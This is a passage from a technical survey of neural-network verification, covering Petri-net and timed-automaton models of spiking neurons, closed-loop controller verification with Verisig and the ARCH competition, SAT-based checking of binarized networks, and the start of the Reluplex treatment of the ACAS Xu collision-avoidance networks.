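Some networks produce a sequence of outputs in which order and timing matter, rather than a single answer such as a diagnosis. A spiking network encodes information in the timing of its neurons' firing. When a network steers a car or an aircraft, each output affects its next input. State-based models suit both kinds of network because the property to prove is about a sequence of events.

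### A neuron that leaks

A spiking neuron receives and sends brief, identical pulses, or spikes, much as a biological neuron does. The standard simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Incoming spikes raise its voltage, which leaks away between them. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, returns to its resting voltage and ignores all input for a short refractory period. Under a constant input current I, the voltage V above rest follows

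τ dV/dt = RI − V,

where R is the neuron's resistance and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks.

In 2026, daCunha, Pena and Turqueti, in *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping*, turned this neuron into a timed Petri net, in which some transitions take a set time. It has five places: "charge", "ready", "recovering", "travelling" (a spike is on its way along the neuron's output fibre) and "output" (the spike has reached the end). The five transitions work as follows:

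- *Input* adds tokens to "charge", but only while "ready" holds a token.
- *Leak* removes one token from "charge" at regular intervals.
- *Spike* fires as soon as "charge" holds at least θ tokens and "ready" holds one. It empties "charge", moves the token from "ready" to "recovering" and adds one to "travelling".
- *Propagate* moves the token from "travelling" to "output" after a delay.
- *Recover* moves the token from "recovering" back to "ready" after the refractory period.

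Suppose θ is 5, each incoming spike adds 3 tokens, and one token leaks every 2 milliseconds. Two spikes 1 millisecond apart bring the charge to at least 5, so the neuron fires. If the spikes come 6 milliseconds apart, all 3 tokens leak away before the next spike, and the neuron never fires.

The net only approximates the equation, because a real membrane leaks faster at higher voltages while the net leaks at a constant rate. To match a given neuron, daCunha and colleagues derive a leak interval of τ/θ. For a typical cortical neuron with τ = 10 milliseconds and θ = 5, that is 2 milliseconds, although the paper gives 4, apparently because of an arithmetic error. They report that the net's firing rate is within 20 percent of the continuous model's at low rates and closer at high rates.

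### Ready or recovering, but never both

The neuron always satisfies

M(ready) + M(recovering) = 1,

where M counts the tokens in a place. *Spike* moves the token one way, *recover* moves it back, and no other transition touches either place. This proof needs no search of the state space, and it holds for every neuron in a network of any size.

daCunha and colleagues also conclude that the net has no deadlock and is live, which means that every transition can always fire again at some later point. They leave out "travelling" and "output", where tokens can pile up without limit, and reduce the rest to three states: resting, charged to the threshold and recovering. These follow one another in a cycle. Leaving out the two places does no harm for a single neuron, since neither can block the cycle.

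The result does not carry over to circuits, though, because a neuron in a circuit may depend on other neurons for input, whereas the single neuron can always receive it from outside. If two resting neurons receive input only from each other, neither will ever fire, and the net is in deadlock from the start.

### Three small circuits

If each input pulse adds w tokens, the pulses come every T milliseconds and one token leaks every T_leak milliseconds, the neuron fires after at most about

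(θ + w) · T / (w − T/T_leak)

milliseconds. With the values above and a pulse every millisecond, this gives 3.2 milliseconds. daCunha and colleagues then add up delays along a path to bound the response of three circuits, which they also simulated.

| Circuit | Neurons | Event | Sum of delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback inhibition | 2 | Inhibition returns to the neuron that caused it | 1 + 18 + 3 = 22 ms |
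| Lateral inhibition | 4 | The more strongly driven neuron suppresses its rival | 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 ms |
| Line detector on a 2 × 2 grid | 10 | The output neuron for horizontal lines first fires | 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 steps |

In the simulation, the line detector's output neuron fired at step 6, and the neuron for vertical lines fired at step 9. The neuron for the correct direction fired twice as often as the one for the other direction.

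The guarantee for feedback inhibition is weaker than it looks. The excitatory neuron fires every 9 milliseconds and the feedback loop takes 22, so daCunha and colleagues divide 22 by 9, round up, and conclude that at most three spikes escape inhibition. They then check that 22 is less than 3 × 9 = 27 and take this as a guarantee against runaway excitation. But because they round up, the check almost always succeeds, and even a 220-millisecond loop that let 25 spikes escape would pass.

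The 22-millisecond figure also depends on the inhibitory neuron firing at once after a single excitatory spike. But each spike delivers only 3 tokens and the threshold is 5, so several spikes have to add up first. In the simulation, the inhibitory neuron fired only every 75 milliseconds, or once for every seven or eight excitatory spikes. The 9-millisecond bound also does not include the time the first neuron needs to charge, which depends on the strength of its input.

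Inhibition doesn't fit the net as defined, because the definition allows only positive connection weights and the simulated inhibitory connection has a weight of −5. The program adds this weight to the charge and can make the charge negative, but a place in a Petri net cannot hold fewer than zero tokens. The structural results therefore don't cover the inhibitory circuits that the group simulated.

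Hardware adds its own timing errors. Over 10,000 trials per delay, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller was never off by more than 1 microsecond, while a Linux workstation was off by up to about 900 microseconds. These are the largest errors observed, so larger ones are possible. daCunha and colleagues have not yet studied how the method scales to large networks.

### Spiking neurons as timed automata

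An earlier model did use a model checker. De Maria, Di Giusto and Laversa (2018), in *Spiking Neural Networks modelled as Timed Automata with parameter learning*, represented each neuron as a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that can delay or force its moves. The neuron has three states. In "accumulate", it adds up the weighted spikes that arrive during a period of length T. In "decide", it computes its new potential

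p = a + ⌊λ · p_old⌋,

where a is the sum just collected, λ is the fraction of the old potential that remains, and the brackets mean rounding down. If p reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and moves to "wait" for a refractory period of length τ. Otherwise it starts accumulating again.

They built the networks in the model checker UPPAAL. One property says that two spikes of the same neuron are always at least T + τ apart:

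G (spike → s ≥ T + τ),

where s is a clock that measures the time since the last spike. For the input they used an automaton that can send a spike at any moment, as long as it leaves a minimum gap after the previous one. The search therefore covers every such sequence of spikes, and unlike a simulation it sets no limit on how long the neuron runs.

De Maria and colleagues also expressed standard neuron behaviours, such as firing at regular intervals under constant input, as temporal formulas. They proved by hand that the model cannot produce several other behaviours. For instance, it cannot fire a burst of spikes less than τ apart, because the minimum gap is T + τ. It also cannot fire once and then stay silent while the same input continues, because its state resets after each refractory period. They proposed a change to the automaton for each missing behaviour.

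They then used counterexamples to train networks. If a neuron fails to fire when the formula requires it, the model checker returns a trace, and an algorithm strengthens the neuron's incoming connections and passes the correction back to earlier neurons. In one four-neuron network, the last neuron fired every 20 time units after three rounds of correction. In another, the algorithm found weights with which one neuron silences the other three by time 70, whichever path the network takes.

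None of the example networks has more than four neurons, and De Maria and colleagues give no running times. With three states per neuron, 20 neurons have about 3.5 billion combinations, before counting potentials and clocks. UPPAAL also does not accept formulas that nest one statement about all paths inside another, such as "The neuron eventually settles into firing with an exact period." The model leaves out the time a spike takes to travel, which daCunha and colleagues include. But De Maria and colleagues' proof of the minimum gap covers all the allowed inputs, while the circuit delays in the Petri net are sums worked out by hand.

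### When each output changes the next input

A network that controls a machine works in a closed loop. It receives the machine's state, outputs an action, and then receives the new state that the action helped produce. The machine and its surroundings are together called the plant.

In the test problem Mountain Car, a car in a valley must reach the top of the right-hand hill but is too weak to drive straight up. It first has to back up the left-hand hill to gain speed. The network reads the position p and the velocity v and returns an acceleration u between −1 and 1. The car then moves according to

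p_next = p + v,
v_next = v + 0.0015u − 0.0025 cos(3p).

A safety property of the network alone could forbid certain accelerations at certain positions, but it could not express the requirement that the car reach the top, which depends on about a hundred consecutive outputs and on the slope of the hill. Closed-loop models can express such goals with deadlines, as well as limits on how far the machine may deviate before reaching them.

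If the plant is linear and moves in discrete steps, an ordinary verifier can check a fixed number of steps written out as one long network. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verisig* that this fails for most machines, because the verifiers handle piecewise-linear functions and the plant's equations are nonlinear. They therefore translated the network into the formalism used to model the plant.

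### A layer as a differential equation

That language is the hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes. In each mode, continuous variables change according to differential equations. When a condition holds, the automaton switches to another mode and may reset its variables. A thermostat, for instance, has the modes "heating" and "off", and the temperature follows a different equation in each.

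The translation works for the sigmoid activation function,

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

because its slope depends only on its own value: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). For a neuron with weighted sum x, Ivanov and colleagues define g(t) = σ(tx), which satisfies

dg/dt = x · g · (1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5.

At t = 1, g equals σ(x), the neuron's output. If x is 2, for example, g starts at 0.5 with a slope of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, flattens as it rises and reaches 0.88 at t = 1. The time t is artificial and unrelated to the car's clock.

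All the neurons in a layer follow their equations together in one mode. At t = 1 the automaton switches to the next mode, uses the results to compute the next layer's weighted sums, and resets every g to 0.5 and t to 0. A network with L layers of N neurons needs L + 1 modes and 2N main variables, a weighted sum and a g for each neuron in a layer. The last mode passes the action to the plant's automaton.

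Ivanov and colleagues prove that, for every sigmoid network of this form, the automaton computes the same function as the network. Their translation also works for the similar tanh function, but not for ReLU. Chan and colleagues' Petri net still lacks a proof that it computes the same function as its network.

Verisig gives the combined automaton to Flow*, an existing tool that computes a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The method is sound, but it is incomplete because the region is usually somewhat too large.

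### Verisig's car and quadrotor

The Mountain Car network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Reaching the top earns a reward of 100, and strong acceleration reduces it. By the usual standard, a network solves the problem if its average reward over 100 test runs is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues instead tried to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

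Ivanov and colleagues split this range into 13 parts, because the network acts very differently from different positions and a single region would have become too large. Verisig verified 12 of them in 465 to 1,424 seconds each, about three hours in total, and showed that the car needs at most 112 steps. It failed on the part from −0.6 to −0.59. The researchers then found a real counterexample there, a car that starts at −0.6 and earns only 88. An average over random starts could easily have hidden this failure.

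In the second case study, a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons flew a simulated quadrotor. Verisig proved that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 metres of its planned path for 30 steps if it starts within 5 centimetres of the plan in each horizontal direction. Verifying each of the 16 parts of this starting area took 647 to 3,534 seconds. At each step, this network chooses one of eight actions instead of returning a number. Whenever the region contains states that lead to different actions, Verisig has to follow each action, which could in principle produce up to 8^30 paths (about 10^27).

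Ivanov and colleagues also timed Verisig against an optimisation solver on networks without a plant, with two to ten layers of 16 to 128 neurons. The solver replaced each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces. It was faster on small or shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

### How the error grows

To verify a loop, a tool uses the region computed at one step as the input to the next, so errors can build up. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller returns u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true state halves at every step. But a tool that keeps only ranges adds the range of x, −1 to 1, to the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed one is about ±58.

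The ranges don't show that u depends on x. Later tools keep this dependence by writing both in terms of shared variables. If x = e and u = −0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, their sum is exactly 0.5e. Zonotopes describe regions with such linear expressions, and star sets add linear constraints on the shared variables. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of these variables. A Taylor model is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small range for the remaining error.

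Curved functions still add some error at every step. If each step adds an error ε and the system multiplies existing errors by a factor a, the total after n steps is

ε · (aⁿ − 1) / (a − 1).

With ε = 0.001 and a = 1.1, that is 0.016 after 10 steps, 1.2 after 50 and 138 after 100. The real growth can be faster, because a larger region also loosens the bounds on the network, which increases ε.

Splitting the starting states, as in branch and bound, reduces the error, but halving the range of each of six variables gives 64 regions. Verisig 2.0 instead tries to keep the error range small by rewriting the Taylor models, a technique called preconditioning. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) cites Verisig 2.0 alongside a case study by the same group on an autonomous racing car.

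### The 2026 competition for control loops

The ARCH workshop compares tools for such loops every year. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models from Flow*, the tool behind Verisig. The table shows some of the results.

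| Benchmark | Hidden layers | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: keep a safe distance for 5 s | 5 of 20 | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor: settle at a set height within 5 s | 3 of 64 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 2 of 64 | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2 of 64 | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
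| Spacecraft docking: obey a speed limit for 40 s | 2 of 256 | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Cart balancing a pole for 10 s | – | proved for a smaller starting set, 227 s | unknown | no result |

CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 regions. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking the range of each of the six uncertain variables a hundredfold, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The two robot controllers are the same size, but the robust one was much easier to verify because it was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The size of a network alone therefore doesn't determine how hard it is to verify.

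Nearly every attempt failed on two benchmarks, the cart and the spacecraft. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps, and the final position and angle must be within 0.001 of their targets. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent steps cause the difficulty. They attribute the spacecraft's difficulty to its speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of its distance from the target. CORA's developers report that the computed region "explodes over time" while simulated flights stay stable, so growing errors probably contribute too.

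The VerticalCAS benchmark shows why verifying a closed loop requires more than checking single outputs. Every second, nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, are used to advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft is about 130 feet below, and the vertical distance must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Advice that seems sensible at each moment may still come too late, and the outcome also depends on how strongly the pilot responds.

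The tools ran the benchmark with a pilot who always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, and two of them also ran it with a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. When the aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, the property holds for both pilots. At 22.5 it holds for the first and fails for the second, and at 25.5 and 28.5 it fails for both. The full property covers every sequence of choices the pilot could make, up to 3^10 = 59,049 of them. The failures disprove it for the three faster descents, but the proofs at 19.5 cover only two ways of flying. An acceleration that looks safer at first could lead to different advice and a closer encounter later.

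The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals, so it solves a different problem. Under this assumption, one pendulum controller violates a property that the other three tools proved for the original timing.

Progress has slowed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) reported better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. In 2026, the tools proved and disproved essentially the same properties as in 2025, and the main improvement was in the speed of JuliaReach, whose time for one double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, while verifiers that check a network without its plant can handle larger networks.

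## Binary networks checked with logic solvers

A classifier that gives one answer per input has no sequence of events to model, so one can translate the network directly into a logical formula, without a state model, and use a solver for the search. Binary networks suit this method best because each neuron has only two values, which a formula can treat as true and false. Chan and colleagues also used binary networks for their Petri net, so the two methods can be compared directly on the two-input example.

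### How a SAT solver searches

Most SAT (satisfiability) solvers take a formula written as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and every clause must hold. For example, (a or b), (not a or c) and (not c) all hold only if c is false, a is false and b is true.

With n variables there are 2^n combinations. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, describe how modern solvers avoid trying most of them:

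1. Guess the value of one variable.
2. Work out what follows. If all entries in a clause but one are false, the last one must be true.
3. If a clause turns out false, trace the contradiction back to the guesses that caused it. Add a new clause that rules out this combination of guesses, and continue.

One learned clause can rule out a huge number of combinations. If the solver reaches a contradiction that doesn't depend on any guess, the formula has no solution.

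To verify a binary network, one adds the conditions that the input is allowed and the output forbidden, just as for a ReLU network.

### A neuron as a count

Let true stand for +1 and false for −1. An input agrees with its weight if both are +1 or both are −1, and their product is then +1. If a of a neuron's D inputs agree, the weighted sum is a − (D − a) = 2a − D. With a bias b, the neuron returns +1 exactly when 2a − D + b is at least 0, which means

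a ≥ (D − b)/2.

Since a is a whole number, rounding the right-hand side up to a whole number k does not change the condition. The neuron then returns +1 exactly when at least k of its inputs agree with their weights, which is a cardinality constraint. An input with weight −1 appears negated. For example, a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1 and no bias returns +1 if at least two of x1, not x2 and x3 are true.

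Narodytska and colleagues show that the same rounding works for batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each sum with real numbers before Sign applies. Rescaling changes only the threshold the sum must reach. In one of their examples the threshold is about −1.27, and because the sum is a whole number, a threshold of −1 gives the same result. The formula therefore contains no real numbers for the solver to round.

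### The two-input network in nine clauses

Every neuron in the two-input network has two inputs and no bias, so k is 1:

h1 if and only if (not x1 or x2),
h2 if and only if (x1 or not x2),
y if and only if (not h1 or not h2).

Each line becomes three clauses. For h1 they are (not h1 or not x1 or x2), (h1 or x1) and (h1 or not x2). The whole network takes five variables and nine clauses. Here k equals 1 because Sign(0) is defined as +1. If Sign(0) were −1, both inputs would have to agree, and every "or" in the three lines above would become "and".

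At (−1, −1) the network predicts −1. Adding the clauses (not x1), (x2) and (y) tests whether flipping x2 changes this prediction. Because x1 is false, h1 must be true. Because x1 is false and x2 is true, h2 must be false, and that makes y true, as the query requires. The solver finds this solution without guessing.

A robustness query leaves the choice of input open. If at most one input may flip, the clause (not x1 or not x2) replaces (not x1) and (x2). Suppose the solver tries setting x1 to false. Then h1 must be true, h2 must be false because y is true, and x2 must be true, which is the same counterexample. If both inputs must flip, h1 and h2 are true and y is false. This contradicts the clause (y), so flipping both inputs doesn't change the prediction.

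This network's Petri net has 66 places, while its formula has five variables. The formula represents a weight by the presence or absence of a "not", needs no variables for products, and has no cycle to reset. Changing a weight means rewriting three clauses instead of moving one token, which is hardly more work.

### Larger neurons

With more inputs, "at least k of D" no longer fits into a few clauses. Without extra variables, the encoding needs a separate clause for every group of D − k + 1 inputs, requiring at least one of them to agree. A neuron with 784 inputs and no bias has k = 392, so it would need more than 10^234 clauses.

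Narodytska and colleagues avoid this with a sequential counter. Let r(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i inputs agree. Then

r(i, j) if and only if r(i − 1, j) or (r(i − 1, j − 1) and input i agrees).

This takes about D × k extra variables, or 307,328 for the neuron with 784 inputs. The counter does in logic what the chained sum does in a Petri net, but it needs no unfolding.

### The first tests on handwritten digits

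In 2018 Narodytska and colleagues tested this encoding on networks with about 198,000 weights and four hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. They used three versions of the MNIST digits: plain, rotated, and on a photographic background. They took 200 correctly classified images from each version. Every pixel could change by up to 1, 3 or 5 brightness levels, and the solver had 300 seconds per image. The formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

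They also tried splitting the formula after the first layer. The solver finds outputs of that layer that some allowed input can produce, then checks whether the remaining layers could turn them into a wrong answer. If not, it identifies which of those values are enough to rule out a wrong answer and excludes every set of outputs that contains them. For comparison, they gave the same problems to an integer-programming solver, which works with linear inequalities over whole numbers. The table shows how many of the 200 images each method settled.

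| Images | Largest change | Whole formula | Split formula | Integer programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 level | 180 | 171 | 130 |
| Plain | 5 levels | 191 | 188 | 165 |
| Rotated | 1 level | 179 | 197 | 125 |
| Rotated | 5 levels | 196 | 198 | 170 |
| Photographic background | 1 level | 191 | 191 | 143 |
| Photographic background | 5 levels | 104 | 116 | 70 |

The two SAT methods took 13 to 80 seconds on average for the images they settled. The counts of settled images include counterexamples as well as proofs. For digits on a photographic background, 138 of the 191 answers at one level were proofs of robustness. At five levels, about 2 percent of the brightness range, the split formula gave four proofs. Allowing larger changes makes counterexamples easier to find but the remaining proofs harder. The easier counterexamples probably explain why the counts for plain digits rose.

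### Changing the solver and the training

Jia and Rinard sped this up by changing both the solver and the networks. Their solver, MiniSatCS, keeps each cardinality constraint whole instead of translating it into clauses, and counts how many inputs are known to agree or disagree. For example, if a neuron outputs +1 when at least two of its three inputs agree, the solver can set the output to +1 once two are known to agree. If the output must be +1 and one input disagrees, the other two must agree. Handling constraints this way made the solver more than a hundred times faster than the unmodified version.

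The changes to training made an even larger difference. Setting a weight to zero removes a connection and shortens the constraint. The usual method removed most weights in one large layer but few in the others, so Jia and Rinard trained a separate on-off switch for each weight, which spread the zeros more evenly. They also penalised large bounds in the constraints, because a solver can determine a neuron's output much earlier when the bound is 3 than when it is 150.

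The table gives average solving times for 40 images, with a limit of one hour each. CIFAR10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Change in training | Effect on the network | Solving time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even removal of weights, small network, MNIST | Zeros in first layer: 16% to 91% | 756 s to 0.002 s | 97.6% to 97.4% |
| Small bounds, large network, MNIST | Average bound: 148 to 2.7 | 2,443 s to 0.005 s | 98.9% to 96.3% |
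| Small bounds, large network, CIFAR10 | Average bound: 124 to 2.1 | 206 s to 0.009 s | 53.9% to 35.2% |

The speedup reduced accuracy only slightly on digits, but on photographs the network lost about a third of its correct answers. The networks also round each pixel in steps of twice the permitted change, which makes the search easier too, because each pixel can then usually take no more than two values.

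The large MNIST network classified 77.6 percent of the test images correctly and provably continued to do so when every pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Verification took about 0.12 seconds per image, including the time to build the formula, and gave a definite answer for every image. A strong gradient-based attack failed on 87.9 percent of the images, so about one image in ten has a counterexample that the attack missed.

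Jia and Rinard report that their verification was 338 to 2,441 times faster than published results for an exact verifier on real-valued networks with the same layers. But the real-valued networks were often more robust. On CIFAR10 with changes of up to 2/255, the better of two real-valued networks reached 45.9 percent provably robust accuracy, compared with 30.5 percent for the better binary network. At 8/255, the binary network was slightly ahead, with 22.6 percent compared with 20.3 percent.

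Encoding networks as formulas also makes them easy to combine. Jia and Rinard combined two MNIST networks into a system that rejects an image when the two disagree, then searched for inputs on which both give the same wrong answer. Such inputs existed for 17 percent of the images, while inputs that the better network alone misclassified existed for 22 percent.

### Proofs that another program can check

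Standard SAT solvers can produce a proof when they find no solution, and a separate program can check it. MiniSatCS cannot produce such a proof because the usual proof format has no steps for cardinality constraints. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) made checkable proofs possible with these constraints by adding them to another solver, CryptoMiniSat, along with matching proof steps and a formally verified checker.

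On a set of robustness problems, their tools produced checked answers for 99 percent of the queries, compared with 62 percent for the best earlier method. They were also nine times faster than earlier approaches that produce checkable proofs. The checker exposed a bug in their solver during development. At the time, verifiers for real-valued networks had no fully verified proof checker.

### Counting the counterexamples

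One counterexample is enough to make a property false, and further counterexamples don't change that result. Yang and colleagues expect nearly every trained network to have some, so they also ask what share of the allowed inputs violates the property. For the two-input network at (−1, −1) with at most one flip, two of the three allowed inputs change the prediction, so the share is two thirds.

If a SAT encoding allows several values of an extra variable, such as r(i, j), for the same input, a solution counter will count that input several times. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) therefore uses an encoding in which the input fixes every extra variable, so each counterexample corresponds to exactly one solution.

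Approximate counters estimate the number of solutions without listing them one by one. They add random conditions, such as "an odd number of these variables are true", each of which keeps about half of the solutions. If ten conditions leave 30 solutions, the original formula had about 30 × 2^10, or roughly 31,000. The counter that Yang and colleagues use guarantees an answer within a chosen factor of the true count, with a chosen probability. Their version gave certified answers to 86 percent of the counting queries, compared with 4 percent for the earlier method.

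Random sampling is simpler when violations are common, but it tends to miss rare ones. The counter can still estimate what share of the allowed inputs are violations, even when they are rare. This share is based on the assumption that all allowed inputs are equally likely, which may be reasonable for sensor noise. It is much less useful for assessing the risk from an attacker, who will search for a counterexample and needs only one.

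A decision diagram that represents a network's output in terms of its inputs can give the exact share of inputs that lead to a particular output. Working upwards from the ends of the branches, one gives each node the average of the values of the two branches below it. In the two-input network, exactly one value of x2 leads to +1 for each value of x1. Both x2 nodes therefore get one half, as does the x1 node, so half of all inputs give +1. Counting is quick once the diagram exists, but the diagram for a whole layer of neurons can grow too large to build, as in symbolic model checking.

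### Tsetlin machines

A Tsetlin machine is close to a logical formula because it learns patterns such as (x1 and not x2). Half of the patterns vote for a class and half vote against it. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) gives each pattern a variable and uses a sequential counter to count the votes on each side. The class has at least as many votes for it as against it if, for every number j, having at least j votes against it implies having at least j votes for it. This takes two counters per class, whereas a binary network needs one for every neuron.

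In their small example, the patterns (x1 and x2) and (not x1 and not x2) vote for the class, while (x1 and not x2) and (not x1 and x2) vote against it. The machine therefore returns true when the inputs are equal, the opposite of XOR. To check robustness, they add a variable for each input that records whether it is flipped, and a counter that limits the number of flips. Przybysz and colleagues applied this method to MNIST and film reviews, and report accuracy and robustness competitive with binary networks. In the worst case, verification time still grows exponentially with the size of the machine.

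The paper defines a tied vote as negative, but its formula treats a tie as positive. The small example never ties, because exactly one of its four patterns is true for any input. A larger machine might tie, and the formula would then describe a different classifier. This is probably a slip, but the theorem as written, that the formula and machine agree, does not hold for ties.

### One bit or many

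*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding an input for which a binary network returns +1 is NP-complete. To show that the problem is this hard, the proof rewrites any SAT problem as a network. A clause with three entries becomes the neuron

Sign(x1 + x2 + x3 + 2),

which returns −1 only if all three inputs are −1. A final neuron can then return +1 only if every clause neuron does. A method that was fast on every binary network would therefore be fast on every SAT problem. Jia and Rinard's times depend on having trained networks that avoid the hard cases.

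Quantized networks store each number in a few bits, often eight. Narodytska and colleagues note that their approach could in principle handle a fixed number of bits, though scaling would be harder. For 8-bit networks the problem remains in NP, because one can guess an input and check it by running the network.

Exact verification of quantized networks becomes PSPACE-hard if the number of bits is part of the problem and is written as an ordinary numeral. A seven-digit numeral can specify numbers a million bits long, so writing down one guess may take time exponential in the length of the problem's description.

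A reduction from Petri nets shows why the problem is hard. For a 1-safe net with P places, the neural network has one input per place, each 2^P bits long. Bit t records whether the place holds a token after t steps. Multiplying an input by a weight of 2 shifts its bits by one position, so each marking lines up with the next. The network outputs both the original and the shifted numbers, and a property compares them bit by bit to check that each marking repeats the previous one or follows from it by one firing, and that the target marking appears somewhere. The network can then produce a forbidden output exactly when the net can reach the target, and deciding whether a 1-safe net can reach a given marking is PSPACE-complete.

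For Chan and colleagues' net, each of the 66 inputs would need 2^66 bits, or about nine billion gigabytes. The result is therefore about how the problem states its bit widths and has little bearing on networks that people build.

### Binary networks for traffic signs

The largest binary networks in the 2026 verification competition recognise German traffic signs. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara proposed the benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues give these details:

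| Image size | Parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,775,264 | 2,368 | 96.5% |
| 48 × 48 | 905,120 | 832 | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.5% |

Each network is tested on three images with five limits on the change to each pixel value (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15), for a total of 45 instances. The tools had up to 480 seconds for each instance. α,β-CROWN solved 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one, and no other tool solved any. All of these answers were counterexamples.

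Proofs are lacking partly because the networks violate at least 36 of the 45 properties. No one has determined whether the other nine hold.

The difficulty depends on more than size. Jia and Rinard's large MNIST network has about two million weights, judging by its layer sizes, before training sets most of them to zero, yet their solver settles an image in a fraction of a second. However, they trained the network to be easy to verify, and their solver handles cardinality constraints directly. The leading competition tools rely on bounds, which work poorly with Sign. If a neuron's sum lies between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU keeps the range narrow, between 0 and 0.1, but Sign can return either −1 or +1, and the bounds for the next layer must cover both. None of the competition's entrants describes a solver built for binary networks, so how well one would do on the traffic signs is unknown.

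## Aircraft collision avoidance: from constraint solving to bounds

Bounds work better on ReLU than on Sign, and the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance show how much they can help. Researchers have used these networks as a benchmark since 2017, when a single proof could take two days. In 2026, three tools settled every instance of the benchmark, each in less than two minutes. Much of the speedup came from computing bounds instead of exact solutions, and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

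### A table replaced by 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks and needs less than 3 MB. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests still left gaps between the tested points.

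Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers of 50, and five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, as an angle from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

The angles are in radians. Two more quantities determine which network runs: the previous advisory, which has five values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

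Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 1 says that if the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60,
then y_clear ≤ 1,500.

Property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict":

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
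then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second. Katz and colleagues tested property 3 on only 42 networks. They left out the three networks used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will not be lost for at least 60 seconds, presumably because the aircraft would pass at different heights long before then. Later work applied the property to all 45 networks. The three violations that Reluplex and Marabou found in the comparison with FANNet+ probably come from these three networks, for which "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

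### Delaying the split

A ReLU neuron is linear as long as it stays on or off. Once the state of all 300 neurons is fixed, the network and the property become a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such sets, can then find a solution or show that none exists. But 300 neurons have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

General-purpose solvers could not handle this. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple queries about two of the networks, allowing four hours per query. Gurobi, an optimisation solver, answered three queries in a second each and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast only when it could avoid splitting into cases. The other four were SMT solvers, of which two answered two queries each and two answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

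Reluplex combines ReLU with simplex. It treats a neuron's weighted sum and its output as two separate variables, lets them disagree for a while, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. For example, suppose a network has one input v, two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), and an output that adds them. The query asks for an input between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex sets every variable to 0 and continues as follows:

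1. The output is too small, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so Reluplex raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
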